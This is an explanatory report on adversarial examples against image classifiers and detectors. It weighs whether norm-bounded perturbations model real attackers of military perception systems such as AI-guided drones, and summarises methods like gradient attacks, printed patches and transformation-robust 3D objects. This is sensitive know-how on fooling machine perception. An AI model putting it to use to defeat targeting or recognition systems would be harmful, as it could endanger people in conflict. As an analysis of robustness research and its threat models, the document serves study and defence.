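# Norm-Bounded Adversarial Perturbations and Realistic Threat Models for Military Perception Systems

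## What a norm-bounded perturbation is, and where one could enter a military sensor system

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has designed to make a machine learning model err. Most research on these examples concerns image recognition, and much of it assumes an attacker who may alter every pixel of a picture, but only by a tiny amount. Researchers measure the size of the change with a mathematical norm and limit it to a number called epsilon. A change within that limit is a norm-bounded perturbation.

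Armed forces now use image recognition in drones and to analyze reconnaissance pictures, so this research is relevant to military systems too. Researchers disagree about how relevant it is. Justin Gilmer and colleagues argued in 2018 that the norm-bounded attacker does not resemble any real one, while others defend this threat model as a minimum test. Judging between these views requires knowing what changes the bound permits and where in a military sensor system someone could make them.

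### Classifiers, detectors and the first adversarial examples

An image classifier takes a picture and returns one label. The picture enters the software as a list of numbers, one for the brightness of each colour in each pixel. A neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic steps with adjustable weights, turns that list into a score for every class, and the highest score determines the label. An object detector also locates objects, returning a box, a confidence score and a category for each one (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2022, *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attack in Computer Vision*). Most military tasks need a detector, since a truck in an aerial picture fills only a small part of it. Detectors are also harder to attack because, according to the US standards institute NIST (2025), the attacker has to defeat the classification in several boxes of different scales instead of changing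 a single label.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported the discovery in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. For each picture that a network labelled correctly, they chose a wrong label and searched for the smallest change that would produce it. They made AlexNet, a well-known classifier of the time, label a varied set of photographs "ostrich". The average distortion was about 0.0065 on a scale where 1 is the full brightness range, or less than two of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file.

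In a comparison with random noise, the direction of a change mattered far more than its size. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 left handwritten digits hardly readable, yet the network still classified 51% of them correctly. Designed changes of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero. Szegedy and colleagues also found that the same altered picture often fooled a second network. Across their digit classifiers, examples made for one model caused error rates between 2% and 87% on another.

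Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, offered an explanation that needs only a little arithmetic. Suppose a model multiplies each of n pixel values by a weight and adds up the results. An attacker who moves every value by epsilon, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative, shifts the total by epsilon × m × n, where m is the average size of a weight. No single value has moved by more than epsilon, but the total shift grows with the number of pixels. Random noise mostly cancels itself out in the same sum. Neural networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave linearly enough for the effect to carry over, and a fast attack built on that assumption did work: one network misread 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. (Epsilon there was 0.25, a quarter of the full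 range. They defended the figure on the ground that the digits are practically black and white, and people can still read them.)

### The standard problem

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the attacker's task the form that most later work uses. Let x be the original image, y its correct label and d the change. The loss L is a number that rises as the model's answer gets worse. The attacker then has to

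maximize L(x + d, y), subject to ‖d‖ₚ ≤ ε,

with every value of x + d still a valid brightness between 0 and 1. The symbol ‖d‖ₚ stands for the Lp norm of d. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, describe the three versions in common use:

- L0 counts the values that have changed, however large each change is. (Carlini and Wagner themselves count pixels, so that a pixel with three altered colours counts once.)
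- L2 is ordinary Euclidean length: square every change, add the squares, take the root.
- L-infinity is the largest single change. It puts no limit on how many values change.

An attacker with full access to the model can calculate the gradient of the loss, which shows in which direction a small change to each pixel value would raise the loss, and how steeply. The fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues takes a single step, moving every value by epsilon in that direction. Projected gradient descent takes many smaller steps, recalculating the gradient after each and bringing the result back inside the limit if a step goes past it. Neither method is certain to find the worst allowed change. Mądry and colleagues restarted projected gradient descent from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and kept reaching similar losses. This suggests that other gradient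 methods would not do much better, though it does not rule out a rare point with a higher loss.

The attack costs little to run. In *Hacking AI*, a policy primer from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2020) used free online computing to alter a photograph of the university's Healy Hall. The classifier's label changed from "castle" with 85.8% confidence to "triceratops" with 99.9%, though the two pictures look the same to a person.

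Goodfellow and colleagues first tied epsilon to the precision of the equipment, arguing that a classifier should not react to differences too small for a sensor or file format to record. That argument concerns cameras and storage, not an attacker's means. Later benchmarks use larger values. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public ranking of defended models, takes its limits from earlier literature, where they were chosen so that the true label should stay the same. The L-infinity limit is 8/255 for CIFAR-10, whose pictures are only 32 pixels wide, and 4/255 for the larger photographs of ImageNet. The top CIFAR-10 model in the paper labelled 92% of untouched pictures correctly and less than 67% under attack.

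A perturbation that is small in this sense can still be detectable. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) reports that simple detection software catches the benchmark's 8/255 attacks almost every time, and that they seem to become easier to detect as resolution rises. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still starts from the small-change definition.

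### What the bound admits and what it leaves out

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, has 150,528 values, three per pixel. Under an L-infinity limit of 8/255, or about 0.031, the attacker may change every value by up to that amount. The largest possible L2 change is then 8/255 times the square root of 150,528, or about 12.2. The stricter of the two RobustBench limits would halve this maximum.

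An attacker could instead rewrite 1% of the values completely and leave the rest unchanged. That is about 1,505 values, or a square of roughly 22 by 22 pixels. If each value moves from one end of the scale to the other, the L2 change is the square root of 1,505, about 39, and the L-infinity change is 1, which exceeds the L-infinity limit by a factor of 32. If the values start at mid-grey, none can move by more than 0.5, but the attacker can still reach an L2 change of about 19 and exceed the L-infinity limit by a factor of 16.

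The order reverses in L0, because the small square changes 1,505 values and the faint pattern changes all 150,528. Which attack is larger therefore depends on the norm. A model that resists every change of up to 8/255 per value may still fail against the square, and a model that resists any change to 1% of the values may still fail against the faint pattern.

### Knowledge of the model, patches and changing views

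So far the attacker has known everything about the model, including its weights, which is called the white-box case. In the black-box case, the attacker doesn't know the model's internals and can at most submit inputs and see the outputs. NIST calls anything in between grey-box, such as when the attacker knows the network's design but not its weights. It considers black-box attacks the most practical, and white-box attacks mainly useful for testing a system against the worst case.

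The cases differ less than they appear to, because adversarial examples carry over from one model to another. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, trained a substitute model on the answers of commercial classifiers, then used adversarial examples made for the substitute to attack the originals. With 800 queries, they reached a misclassification rate of 96% on Amazon's system and 89% on Google's. An army will rarely be able to send 800 queries to an enemy's drone, but Lohn notes that it could instead make an educated guess about which model the drone uses or break into the company that designs it.

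The adversarial patch is a real counterpart to the small square in the worked example. In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) dropped the limit on how far pixel values may move and replaced part of the image. They optimized the pattern over many pictures, positions, sizes and rotations so that it would work without knowledge of the scene. In their demonstration, a classifier labelled a photograph of a banana on a table "banana" with 97% confidence. With a printed sticker beside the fruit, the label became "toaster", at 99%. Anyone could print and use the sticker, but it was a white-box patch, designed with access to the model it fooled. On a phone application whose model they had not used in the design, it worked only when it filled a significant part of the picture.

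A printed pattern also has to survive things that a digital one does not. Wang and colleagues list colour errors from the printer, lighting, shadow, occlusion, rotation and deformation. Perturbations made in the standard way tend to fail here, since they fit one exact array of numbers and the camera never records that array twice. Expectation over transformation, the method of Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, deals with this by putting the variation inside the optimization. The attacker chooses a distribution T of transformations t, such as rotations, changes of distance and lighting, or camera noise, and looks for an input x′ that does well on average:

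maximize E[log P(target label | t(x′))], with t drawn from T,

while keeping the expected difference between t(x′) and t(x) small. At each step the computer draws a few transformations at random, works out the gradient through them and adjusts the pattern. With a three-dimensional object, t can be a complete simulated rendering, and x′ the colouring of its surface.

Athalye and colleagues printed a turtle this way and photographed it from 100 viewpoints. The classifier labeled 82 of the photographs "rifle", gave 16 another wrong label and labeled 2 correctly. It also labeled a baseball "espresso", as intended, in 59 of 100 photographs. An attacker who wants the method to work under a wider range of conditions has to make a larger change to the object. The result also depends on the chosen distribution of conditions, which can only approximate those of a real scene.

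A physical attack changes an object before the sensor records it, and a digital attack changes the data afterward. The turtle was a physical attack, but its makers still tried to keep the change small. Whether an attack is physical or digital is therefore a separate question from how large the change is, and both questions arise for military systems.

### The military perception chain

Lohn diagrams a deployed system as a line running from inputs through one or more models to a human, a decision and an action. For a military sensor, it helps to divide the input stage further.

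| Stage | What happens there | Where an attacker's change would enter |
|---|---|---|
| Scene | Objects, ground and light produce the view | Physical: patches, paint, projected light |
| Atmosphere | Distance, haze and smoke take away contrast and detail | Physical: smoke, for example |
| Sensor | Optics and electronics turn radiation into numbers | The dividing line: physical before it, digital after it |
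| Compression and link | Software shrinks the image; a cable or radio carries it | Digital: altered data in transit or in storage |
| Model | A classifier or detector returns labels and boxes | Digital: altered values just before the model reads them |
| Operator or weapon | A person reviews the output, or a guidance system acts on it | None to the image, though a person may notice something odd |

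The standard problem belongs near the end of this chain. Its d is the difference between two arrays of numbers as they enter the model. The attacker sets each value exactly, which is possible for someone who can write to the data at that point. An attacker using paint can aim for a small change in the final image but cannot set each value, because air, optics and compression all alter the pattern and add errors that may be larger than epsilon. Paint also cannot reach every pixel. As Wang and colleagues remark, nobody can modify the sky, which is why physical attacks concentrate on the object.

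How much of the chain an attacker can reach depends on the system. One military use is analyzing reconnaissance imagery, such as drone video or satellite pictures, which Lohn (2020) already counted among the fields where machine learning had done well. The best-documented use in 2025 and 2026 is guiding small drones in Ukraine. In *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war*, Kakissis (2026) reports for the American broadcaster NPR that both sides fly AI-powered drones.

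Usually, a person picks the target and marks it for the drone's camera and guidance software, which then follows it even if jamming cuts the video or command link. Dnes.bg's *Украинските дронове вече сами довеждат атаката до край след загуба на сигнал*, a Bulgarian report based on Business Insider's interviews, gives the TFL-1, an add-on module made by the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law, as an example. It also mentions systems that navigate by matching camera images with stored satellite maps.

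Other drones look for targets themselves. Experts cited by the BBC say the Hornet can identify and track vehicles after its crew has launched it towards a designated area, and one says its developers trained it on thousands of hours of footage of Russian equipment (reported in Teslova, 2026, *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines*). Dnes.bg, however, says people still largely control the choice of targets. In *Without GPS and constant communication*, a report by the Ukrainian news agency UNN, military analyst Oleksii Hetman explains that the technology compares camera images with preloaded examples and adjusts the engines or control surfaces to steer towards the match.

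In these drones, the camera, the model and the steering are all on one airframe. Jamming can cut off the operator, but it does not let the jammer set the image's pixel values. To do that, an attacker would have to break into the onboard computer, probably before launch. The crew of a truck, by contrast, can change how the truck looks at any time. When reconnaissance imagery travels over a link to a ground station, and perhaps through an archive, before a model processes it, a digital attacker has more places to try to alter it, but each still requires a break-in.

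## The case that norm bounds describe no real attacker

An attacker who has broken into a computer to alter a picture may have no reason to keep the changes small. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) raised this objection more generally in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, asking who would attack in the way most defence papers assume, and why.

"Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research" criticises papers that propose a defence against small perturbations and claim that it makes a system more secure. It does not object to studying small perturbations to learn how neural networks work, and it exempts some older research on spam, malware and network intrusion. Ian Goodfellow, who co-wrote the paper, had helped to define the standard attack in 2014, so the criticism came partly from inside the field.

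### Five action spaces

Gilmer and colleagues classify attackers by action space, meaning the inputs they can supply. The classes differ mainly in whether the attacker is given a starting image and in what must still be true of the image after the attacker changes it.

| Action space | What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | A given input, with changes that no person can detect | No compelling one found |
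| Content-preserving perturbation | A given input, changed in any way that keeps its content | A pirated stream of a boxing match, cropped or refilmed to get past copyright software |
| Non-suspicious input | Any input that looks real to a person | A disguise that gets a banned person past face recognition while guards watch |
| Content-constrained input | Any input that carries the required content | Spam that still delivers its advertisement, or malware that still runs |
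| Unconstrained input | Anything at all | Whatever unlocks a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

Viewers of the pirated match are on the attacker's side and will put up with a badly cropped picture. The guards are against the attacker, but they only watch for something odd and have no original face to compare with the disguise. Comparison with an original matters only in the top row. Limits from tools or physics are a separate question, since a disguise has to be wearable in any of the five rows.

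Military cases fit the scheme fairly well. A crew hiding a truck has to start with that truck and keep it working, which is close to content preservation. A team building a decoy can start from nothing, but the decoy must also look real to a person if a person checks the picture.

For the top row, Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product, service or system whose attacker would need to make an indistinguishable change, and found no compelling example. Subtlety often helps an attacker, who may be able to deny the attack or keep using it for longer. But the attacker doesn't require it, because if an invisible change fails, they can still try a visible one.

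A failed search is weaker evidence than a proof, and the paper describes its scenarios as sketches and a first step. Its examples are also civilian. It does not consider an intelligence service that wants to alter an enemy's imagery archive without being noticed, which is at least a candidate for the top row.

### The rules most papers shared

Well over fifty recent papers follow nearly the same rules, although many never state them. The attacker receives an image drawn at random from the same source as the test data and may change it only within the norm limit. The defender moves first and must withstand any attack these rules allow. Researchers report how often the attack succeeds across a test set.

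Gilmer and colleagues could not place these rules in their own scheme. The closest match is the indistinguishable perturbation, but only if the norm measures what people can see. Three years later, in 2021, *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints* still called Lp norms the de facto standard and described them as either a stand-in for human perception or "some arbitrary limitation on adversarial capabilities". An arbitrary limit may be fine for a benchmark, but treating the score as a measure of security requires a further argument.

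The scores could also be too high. Finding the worst allowed change is computationally intractable in general, so a defence can look strong only because it was tested with a weak attack. By mid-2018, later tests had shown that 18 proposed defences were weaker than reported.

### Pixel distance and human vision

Lp norms are a bad measure of what people notice. Gilmer and colleagues give the example of shifting a whole picture sideways by one pixel. Hardly anyone would notice the shift, but it would change most photographs by a large amount in any Lp norm.

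A one-pixel shift can far exceed the usual norm limit. In a 224 by 224 colour image of a white square, 100 pixels wide, on a black background, shifting the square by one pixel turns one column of 100 pixels black and another white, so 600 values move from one end of the scale to the other. The L-infinity change is 1, while the usual limit is 8/255. The L2 change is the square root of 600, about 24.5, which is about twice the largest L2 change possible within that limit. Only L0 stays low. In a real photograph it would be high too, because nearly all neighbouring pixels differ a little.

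A norm limit can also allow too much, because changes of equal size can look very different. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, compared handwritten digits and found a 7 and a 9 that are only 3.21 apart in L2 distance. Mądry and colleagues designed their defence on these digits for changes of up to 0.3 per pixel. Changing all 784 pixel values in such a picture by 0.3 gives a copy 8.4 away from the original, though it still shows the same digit under a layer of noise. An L2 limit wide enough to include the noisy copy would also let an attacker turn some 7s into 9s, and the model would then be right to change its answer.

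Mahmood Sharif, Lujo Bauer and Michael Reiter asked in a 2018 paper whether Lp norms are suitable for creating and preventing adversarial examples. *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019), which cites them, goes further by using human judgements inside the search. It compares the results with those from the L1 norm, which adds up the sizes of all the changes. Norm-based research has continued. *How Much Do $\ell_1$ Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) also cites Sharif, Bauer and Reiter but still measures attacks by the L1 norm.

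This argument is hard to answer as a point about measurement, but its force as a point about security depends on the norm representing a human observer. When a drone keeps following its target after losing the link to its operator, nobody is comparing the altered image with the original. Human perception then gives no reason to choose any particular epsilon, and the attacker can make much larger changes. However, the argument cannot show that changes within the limit are harmless, and a model that fails under them has a fault whatever the limit was meant to represent.

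### Who chooses the starting image

Under the standard rules, the attacker must start from a randomly chosen image. Spammers, by contrast, compose the whole message. In the example of the banned group, any member may try to enter in any disguise, so there is no single face from which to measure a distance. Malware authors can rewrite their code in many ways that keep it working, and Gilmer and colleagues think it implausible that they would start from a random malicious file and change it as little as possible.

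This objection is strong wherever attackers make the input themselves, as they do with decoys. It is weaker when an attacker has to protect a particular object. The truck crew can't swap the truck for something harder for the model to recognize. But the crew can still make choices that the standard rules leave out, such as where to park, which side to show and what to put next to the vehicle. Each choice changes nearly every pixel the vehicle contributes to the image, and none requires a perturbation in the usual sense.

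### Cheaper ways to the same end

Many papers justify their work with the example of an attacker who alters a stop sign so that self-driving cars ignore it. Gilmer and colleagues respond with a photograph of a stop sign lying on the ground. An attacker can knock a sign over without knowing any machine learning, and the attack works from every angle and in any light. Covering the sign with a bag would also work. Signs already fall over without an attacker, so cars have to cope with missing signs anyway, and their designers need a safeguard that does not depend on the classifier.

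In other popular examples, the attacker also has a better option. Researchers have proposed number plates with small perturbations that cause traffic cameras to misread them. But a person may review the photograph, and a wrongly fined driver can contest the ticket, so the offender would do better to use a clear spray that overexposes the plate. An attacker impersonating someone at a guarded checkpoint would prefer a good prosthetic mask to printed glasses that fool only the camera.

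The comparison holds only if the crude attack achieves the same thing, and often it doesn't quite. Drivers report a fallen sign and the city puts it back up, while a subtle alteration might stay for months. The effort required also depends on scale. Designing a pattern takes expertise once, after which anyone can print it for a thousand vehicles, whereas a person has to knock over each sign separately. The stop sign example therefore refutes a particular account of attackers' motives, and it is fair to expect researchers to say what their attack offers that a simpler one doesn't. The same question applies to an army, which already has paint, netting and smoke.

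### The test set attack

An attacker can sometimes succeed without altering any images, by submitting ordinary ones until the model gets one wrong. Gilmer and colleagues call this the test set attack. Every defence they surveyed is open to it, because each made some errors on unaltered test images.

They describe a phone application that decides whether a picture shows a hot dog. People with apparently no special expertise fooled it for fun, using things like a granola bar, a traffic cone and a dachshund in a hot dog costume. A Twitter search turned up plenty of their successes.

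Many defences raise the error rate on unmodified images, and Gilmer and colleagues cite eleven papers in which this happened. If a model gets 5% of these images wrong, an attacker who draws them at random needs 20 attempts on average to find an error. The best CIFAR-10 model in the RobustBench paper got 8% wrong, which reduces the average to 12 or 13 attempts. A defence that raised the error rate in this way would help a patient attacker even if it hindered a skilled one. Gilmer and colleagues conclude that anyone whose defence raises this error rate should assume it has made the system less secure, though Goodfellow dissented from this part of the paper.

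The argument holds only for an attacker who can try again with little loss, can tell when an attempt has worked, and is satisfied with any error. A spammer meets all three conditions. The crew of a truck under a drone meets none, because a failed attempt may be its last, it can't see the model's output, and it wants one particular object to go unrecognized. Repetition can even work against the crew, since a drone that circles for a minute records many frames and needs to recognize the truck in only some of them. An army that watches from a distance to see which of its decoys draw fire is in a better position, because it can try again.

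Reducing ordinary error does not fully solve the problem either. Gilmer and some of his colleagues had shown, on an artificial dataset, that an attacker could reliably find errors in a model that misclassified fewer than one in a hundred million random inputs. The test set attack is a good reason to report both kinds of error, but it does not show that ordinary accuracy alone measures security.

### Attacks without any norm

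If the norm is the wrong boundary, researchers need another rule for which inputs count. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed using human agreement, in a contest with prize money. Defenders submit a model that classifies a picture as "bird" or "bicycle", or abstains. Attackers get the full code and weights and may submit any picture. An attack succeeds if every human judge agrees that the picture plainly shows one of the two and the model confidently gives the other answer.

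In the contest that Brown and colleagues proposed, a single confident mistake breaks a defence. Each defence must also label at least 80% of a private set of ordinary pictures correctly, because otherwise a model could win by abstaining on every image. The first defence to stay unbroken for 90 days would win half the prize pool. Brown and colleagues also planned a warm-up against three fixed attacks, two that alter pixels and one that rotates and shifts the image, but warned that many entries would probably overfit to those three and fail against others.

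This removes the arbitrary epsilon but makes attacks harder to score. Under the standard rules, an image close to a labelled one inherits its label, so a computer can score millions of attacks. Under the proposal, people have to look at each submission, so each team is limited to ten attacks a day. Chen, Mao and colleagues (2021) applied the idea to a much larger set of classes in *Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition*.

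The option to abstain is poorly suited to some military tasks. Brown and colleagues count it as a success for the defender if the model abstains on every adversarial image. That is reasonable for a system that sorts reconnaissance images and passes doubtful ones to an analyst. But if a drone is searching for vehicles without an analyst and its model abstains on a truck, the drone misses the truck. The contest therefore tests defenses against attackers who want one object mistaken for another, but not against attackers who only want to hide an object.

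### Evidence from working systems

Much of the 2018 critique relies on hypothetical attackers. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) looked for real ones in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, and found no incident they could trace to adversarial examples or gradient calculations.

The researchers then studied a security company's deep learning system for detecting phishing sites, the fake web pages that collect passwords. In July 2022 alone, the system sent human experts some 9,000 samples that it could not classify confidently. The vast majority were unlike anything in the training data. In a small number of the rest, the researchers found evasion tricks that have been known for decades and still worked.

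Two further cases concern the effort an attack takes. Facebook's spam detection has several layers, many of them without deep learning, and a spammer has to get past all of them. In a 2021 contest to slip phishing pages past a detector, the winning team needed 320 queries but was the last to submit, while the third-placed team needed 608 and was the first. Both relied only on what they knew about phishing. Research usually measures the effort of an attack in queries, which here doesn't measure the time people spent. Of 88 papers on attacks against machine learning at the four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, only three gave any cost in money.

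The title claims more than this evidence supports, and Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot yet prove whether real attackers compute gradients. The 9,000 samples included only pages that left the detector in doubt, so a well-made adversarial page that it confidently labelled "harmless" would never have reached the experts. The incident database has a similar gap for military systems, since armies rarely publish how an enemy deceived them. The cases do show that simple attacks are common and effective in ordinary crime, which is good evidence about where most companies should spend their money. They are much weaker evidence about a state that prepares for years to defeat one particular sensor.

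For *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024) asked 271 people who work with AI in industry what outsiders can access. Only 4.1% reported that third parties had enough access at the time of use for a white-box attack, while 34.6% reported enough for a black-box attack.

Even then, the usual assumptions about queries looked wrong. About 15% of respondents said outsiders could typically submit fewer than 100 queries, and about 15% said they could submit an unlimited number. Only 4.8% reported a limit between 100 and 1,000, the range needed by most of the black-box attacks with a stated query budget.

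These figures support a different complaint from that of Gilmer and colleagues. Grosse and colleagues asked about access, and their answers would be the same if every attacker used patches instead of faint noise. They also concluded that all six kinds of attack they studied, including adversarial examples, were possible at some of the companies. The survey measures the access that companies grant, but a military opponent can gain access by capturing equipment. No army offers the enemy a query interface, but an enemy who recovers an intact drone gets its camera, its computer and probably its model. The 4.1% could therefore be far too low for a system that regularly crashes behind enemy lines.

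### When a robust model pays

Suppose that attacks do occur and that a robust model would stop them. It may still not be worth having if it makes more mistakes on ordinary inputs. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, put this trade into an equation. They use the following quantities:

- A is the accuracy of the normal model on ordinary inputs.
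- z is the accuracy that the robust model gives up, so that it is right with probability A − z.
- p is the share of all inputs that are attacks.
- cₙ is the cost of an ordinary error, and cₐ the cost of an error that an attacker has caused.

They assume that every attack on the normal model succeeds, while the robust model treats an attacked input like any other and gets it wrong only at its usual rate. The two models then cost the same when

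cₙ(1 − p)(1 − A) + cₐp = cₙ(1 − p)(1 − A + z) + cₐp(1 − A + z).

The left side is the normal model's bill, with ordinary errors first and successful attacks second. The right side is the same bill for the robust model. The simplified version that the paper prints next does not follow from this equation, but the solution takes only a few lines. Subtract cₙ(1 − p)(1 − A) from both sides:

cₐp = cₙ(1 − p)z + cₐp(1 − A + z).

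Move everything without z to the left:

cₐpA = z[cₙ(1 − p) + cₐp].

The largest loss of accuracy worth accepting is therefore

z = cₐpA / (cₙ(1 − p) + cₐp).

With equal costs, this reduces to z = pA. Raff and colleagues consider a model that is 95% accurate and faces attacks on 1% of its inputs. The robust version may then lose at most 0.95 percentage points of accuracy, so it has to be at least 94.05% accurate to be worth building. If an adversarial error costs ten times as much as an ordinary one, the tolerable loss grows to about 8.7 points. The table gives the tolerable loss in percentage points for other values, with A = 0.95.

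| Share of inputs that are attacks | Equal costs | Adversarial error costs 10 times as much | 100 times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1 | 0.9 | 8.6 |
| 1% | 0.95 | 8.7 | 47.7 |
| 10% | 9.5 | 50.0 | 87.2 |

The answer therefore depends almost entirely on two numbers that nobody knows well. Raff and colleagues themselves call equal costs unrealistic. A bank can often recover money it lent by mistake, but not money a fraudster has moved abroad, and the two losses may differ by several orders of magnitude.

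In a comparison that Gilmer and colleagues reprint, one defended model was better than an undefended one only if attackers using the assumed method were present at least 7.1% of the time. Another defended model was not the best choice at any attack rate.

Raff and colleagues estimate that training a robust model can easily take 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as training a normal one. They advise most companies against robust training and recommend cheaper measures first, such as restricting who may use the model, checking a random sample of its answers and retraining it often enough that old attacks stop working. They also judge white-box attacks on deployed models impractical in most businesses, because an attacker with that much access usually has an easier way to do harm.

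They make exceptions, and several apply to military systems. They think governments face a special risk because hostile states have the resources to try many kinds of attack at once. In their case studies, robust models were also most useful when attackers had already stolen data or had the product itself, as with an antivirus program that anyone could buy and take apart. An army whose drone has been captured is in much the same position as the antivirus company.

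In military use, the tolerable loss can be higher or lower, depending on how much harm each kind of error does. An ordinary error by a reconnaissance model might mean one overlooked truck, in a picture that an analyst may see anyway. An enemy who has found a working pattern can put it on every truck and wait until it matters, so that the errors happen together when they do the most harm. This raises cₐ well above cₙ. But ordinary errors can also kill people, as when a drone mistakes a civilian bus for a military vehicle. A robust model that makes such mistakes more often does a kind of harm that bank models and spam filters don't. Where cₙ is as high as cₐ, the tolerable loss falls back to pA.

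The value of p varies just as much between systems. Most pictures in a satellite archive show nothing an enemy has prepared, so p may be tiny. For a drone on its final approach to a vehicle with a prepared crew, nearly every frame contains an attack. The same army could reasonably want a robust model for the drone and a normal one for the archive.

One assumption in the equation is too kind to robust models. The leading CIFAR-10 model in the RobustBench paper was right on less than 67% of attacked pictures, far below its ordinary accuracy. If s is the share of attacked inputs that the robust model gets right, the same algebra gives

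z = cₐps / (cₙ(1 − p)).

With s = 0.67 and attacks on 1% of inputs, the tolerable loss of accuracy is about 0.7 percentage points if errors under attack are as harmful as other errors, and 6.8 points if they are ten times as harmful. Both figures are somewhat lower than before. But the 67% applies to changes of at most 8/255 per pixel value. If the enemy uses paint and netting instead, and the robust model does no better against them than the normal one, s is zero and no loss of accuracy is worth accepting, however harmful the errors are.

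## The case for keeping norm bounds as a minimum test

Robust training can protect a drone against paint and netting only if it also helps with changes much larger than those it was designed for. Researchers who defend norm bounds mostly accept this. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) call the norm-bounded threat model highly limited in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing defences, but still recommend working on it. They see it as a test that a good model should pass, whoever the enemy is.

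### Labels without a human judge

Without a norm limit, people have to judge each altered picture, as in the bird-or-bicycle contest. If the limit is small enough that no allowed change can turn a truck into something else, every altered picture of a truck can keep its original label without anyone checking it. Gilmer and colleagues call this label propagation, and they grant that scoring answers automatically is difficult in other settings.

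Croce and colleagues base their benchmark on the same idea. They define robust accuracy as the share of test pictures that a model labels correctly under every allowed change, which only makes sense if none of those changes alters the correct label.

On this view, epsilon marks how far a label can be trusted. It need not match what an enemy can change or what a person can see, so part of the 2018 critique loses its force. The limit may leave out an image shifted by one pixel, because a labelling rule can omit any number of images as long as it labels the rest correctly. A limit that is too wide is still a serious fault, because some images then get the wrong label.

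A military tester would have to check this again, since limits chosen for ordinary photographs may be too wide for faint objects. Suppose a truck is 10 brightness steps (of 255) lighter than the ground around it. An attacker who darkens the truck by 5 steps and lightens the ground by 5 removes the truck from the picture while staying within the common limit of 8. No model could then find the truck, so counting the miss as an error would wrongly blame the model. At a limit of 8, the same can happen to any object that differs from its background by 16 steps or less.

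### A deliberately simple problem

According to Gilmer and colleagues, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) intended attacks limited to small changes as a toy problem that would be easy to score, and they hoped any solution would also help with harder problems. In *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018) also describe the bounded attacker as a simplification that suits benchmarks, and they expect real attackers to use other means, such as the adversarial patch.

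Failing the toy problem still matters, and for some attackers this follows from logic alone. Let R(S) be the share of pictures that a model labels correctly under every change in a set S. If an attacker has a larger set T, which contains everything in S, then

R(T) ≤ R(S),

because every change in S that fools the model is also available in T. Kannan and colleagues measured an accuracy of 0.7% for a normally trained ImageNet model under attacks of up to 16/255. An intruder who knows the model and can rewrite the image file at will can do everything those attacks do, so the model would score at most 0.7% against the intruder too.

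The inequality does not cover an attacker who paints a truck, because paint can't set every pixel value and so the set of physical changes doesn't contain the set of digital ones. A model could in principle fail every bounded attack and still recognize every painted truck. Carlini and colleagues instead rely on a judgement that a model without robustness to small changes will "almost certainly" lack it under more realistic threat models as well. This is an empirical claim, and it could be wrong for some models.

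Carlini and colleagues also give reasons for these tests that don't involve an enemy. Random testing rarely finds rare failures. If a system fails once in a billion cases, a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing it. An attacker searches for failures directly, so if a strong search finds none, chance is unlikely to produce one either. This reasoning applies to a drone's camera, which adds some noise to every frame, but only while the noise stays within the tested limit. The test is also very strict, since networks tolerate far more random noise than noise designed to fool them. Finally, they treat small-change tests as a measure of how far machines still are from human vision. Such changes can often reduce a model to guessing, even where it normally outperforms people.

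### Comparing defences

A fixed limit makes robustness claims easier to refute. Carlini and colleagues point out that without a threat model, such claims are often either impossible to refute or trivially false. Once a defence states its limit, other researchers know what would count as breaking it. A successful attack outside the limit may still be worth publishing, but it doesn't break the defence.

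The RobustBench ranking applies one standard test of this kind, AutoAttack, to many models. AutoAttack runs four attacks in sequence, trying each only on the images where the earlier ones failed. The result is an upper bound on robust accuracy, since a better attack could find more errors. Croce and colleagues exclude models that have a random component, have zero gradients or run an optimization for each image, because these features usually hinder the attack without making the model much more robust. This makes the ranking more reliable but leaves some defences out.

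In April 2026, the top CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench, from a 2024 paper, correctly labelled 93.68% of unaltered pictures and 73.71% under attack. The leader in 2021 scored less than 67% under attack. The 2026 runner-up at first appeared to reach 75.28%, but a further attack lowered its score to 73.10%. On CIFAR-100, which has pictures of the same size but 100 classes, the leader reached only 42.66% under attack. To produce a comparable ranking for camouflage, researchers would first have to agree on vehicles, backgrounds, sensors and distances.

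### What a certificate proves

Attacking a model can reveal a failure, but proves little if the attack does not succeed. A certificate is a proof that no attack up to a given size can succeed. For a picture x and a radius ε, it guarantees that the model gives the same answer for every x + d with ‖d‖ₚ ≤ ε. This guarantee covers attack methods not yet invented, and it holds even if an enemy captures a drone carrying the model and reads its weights.

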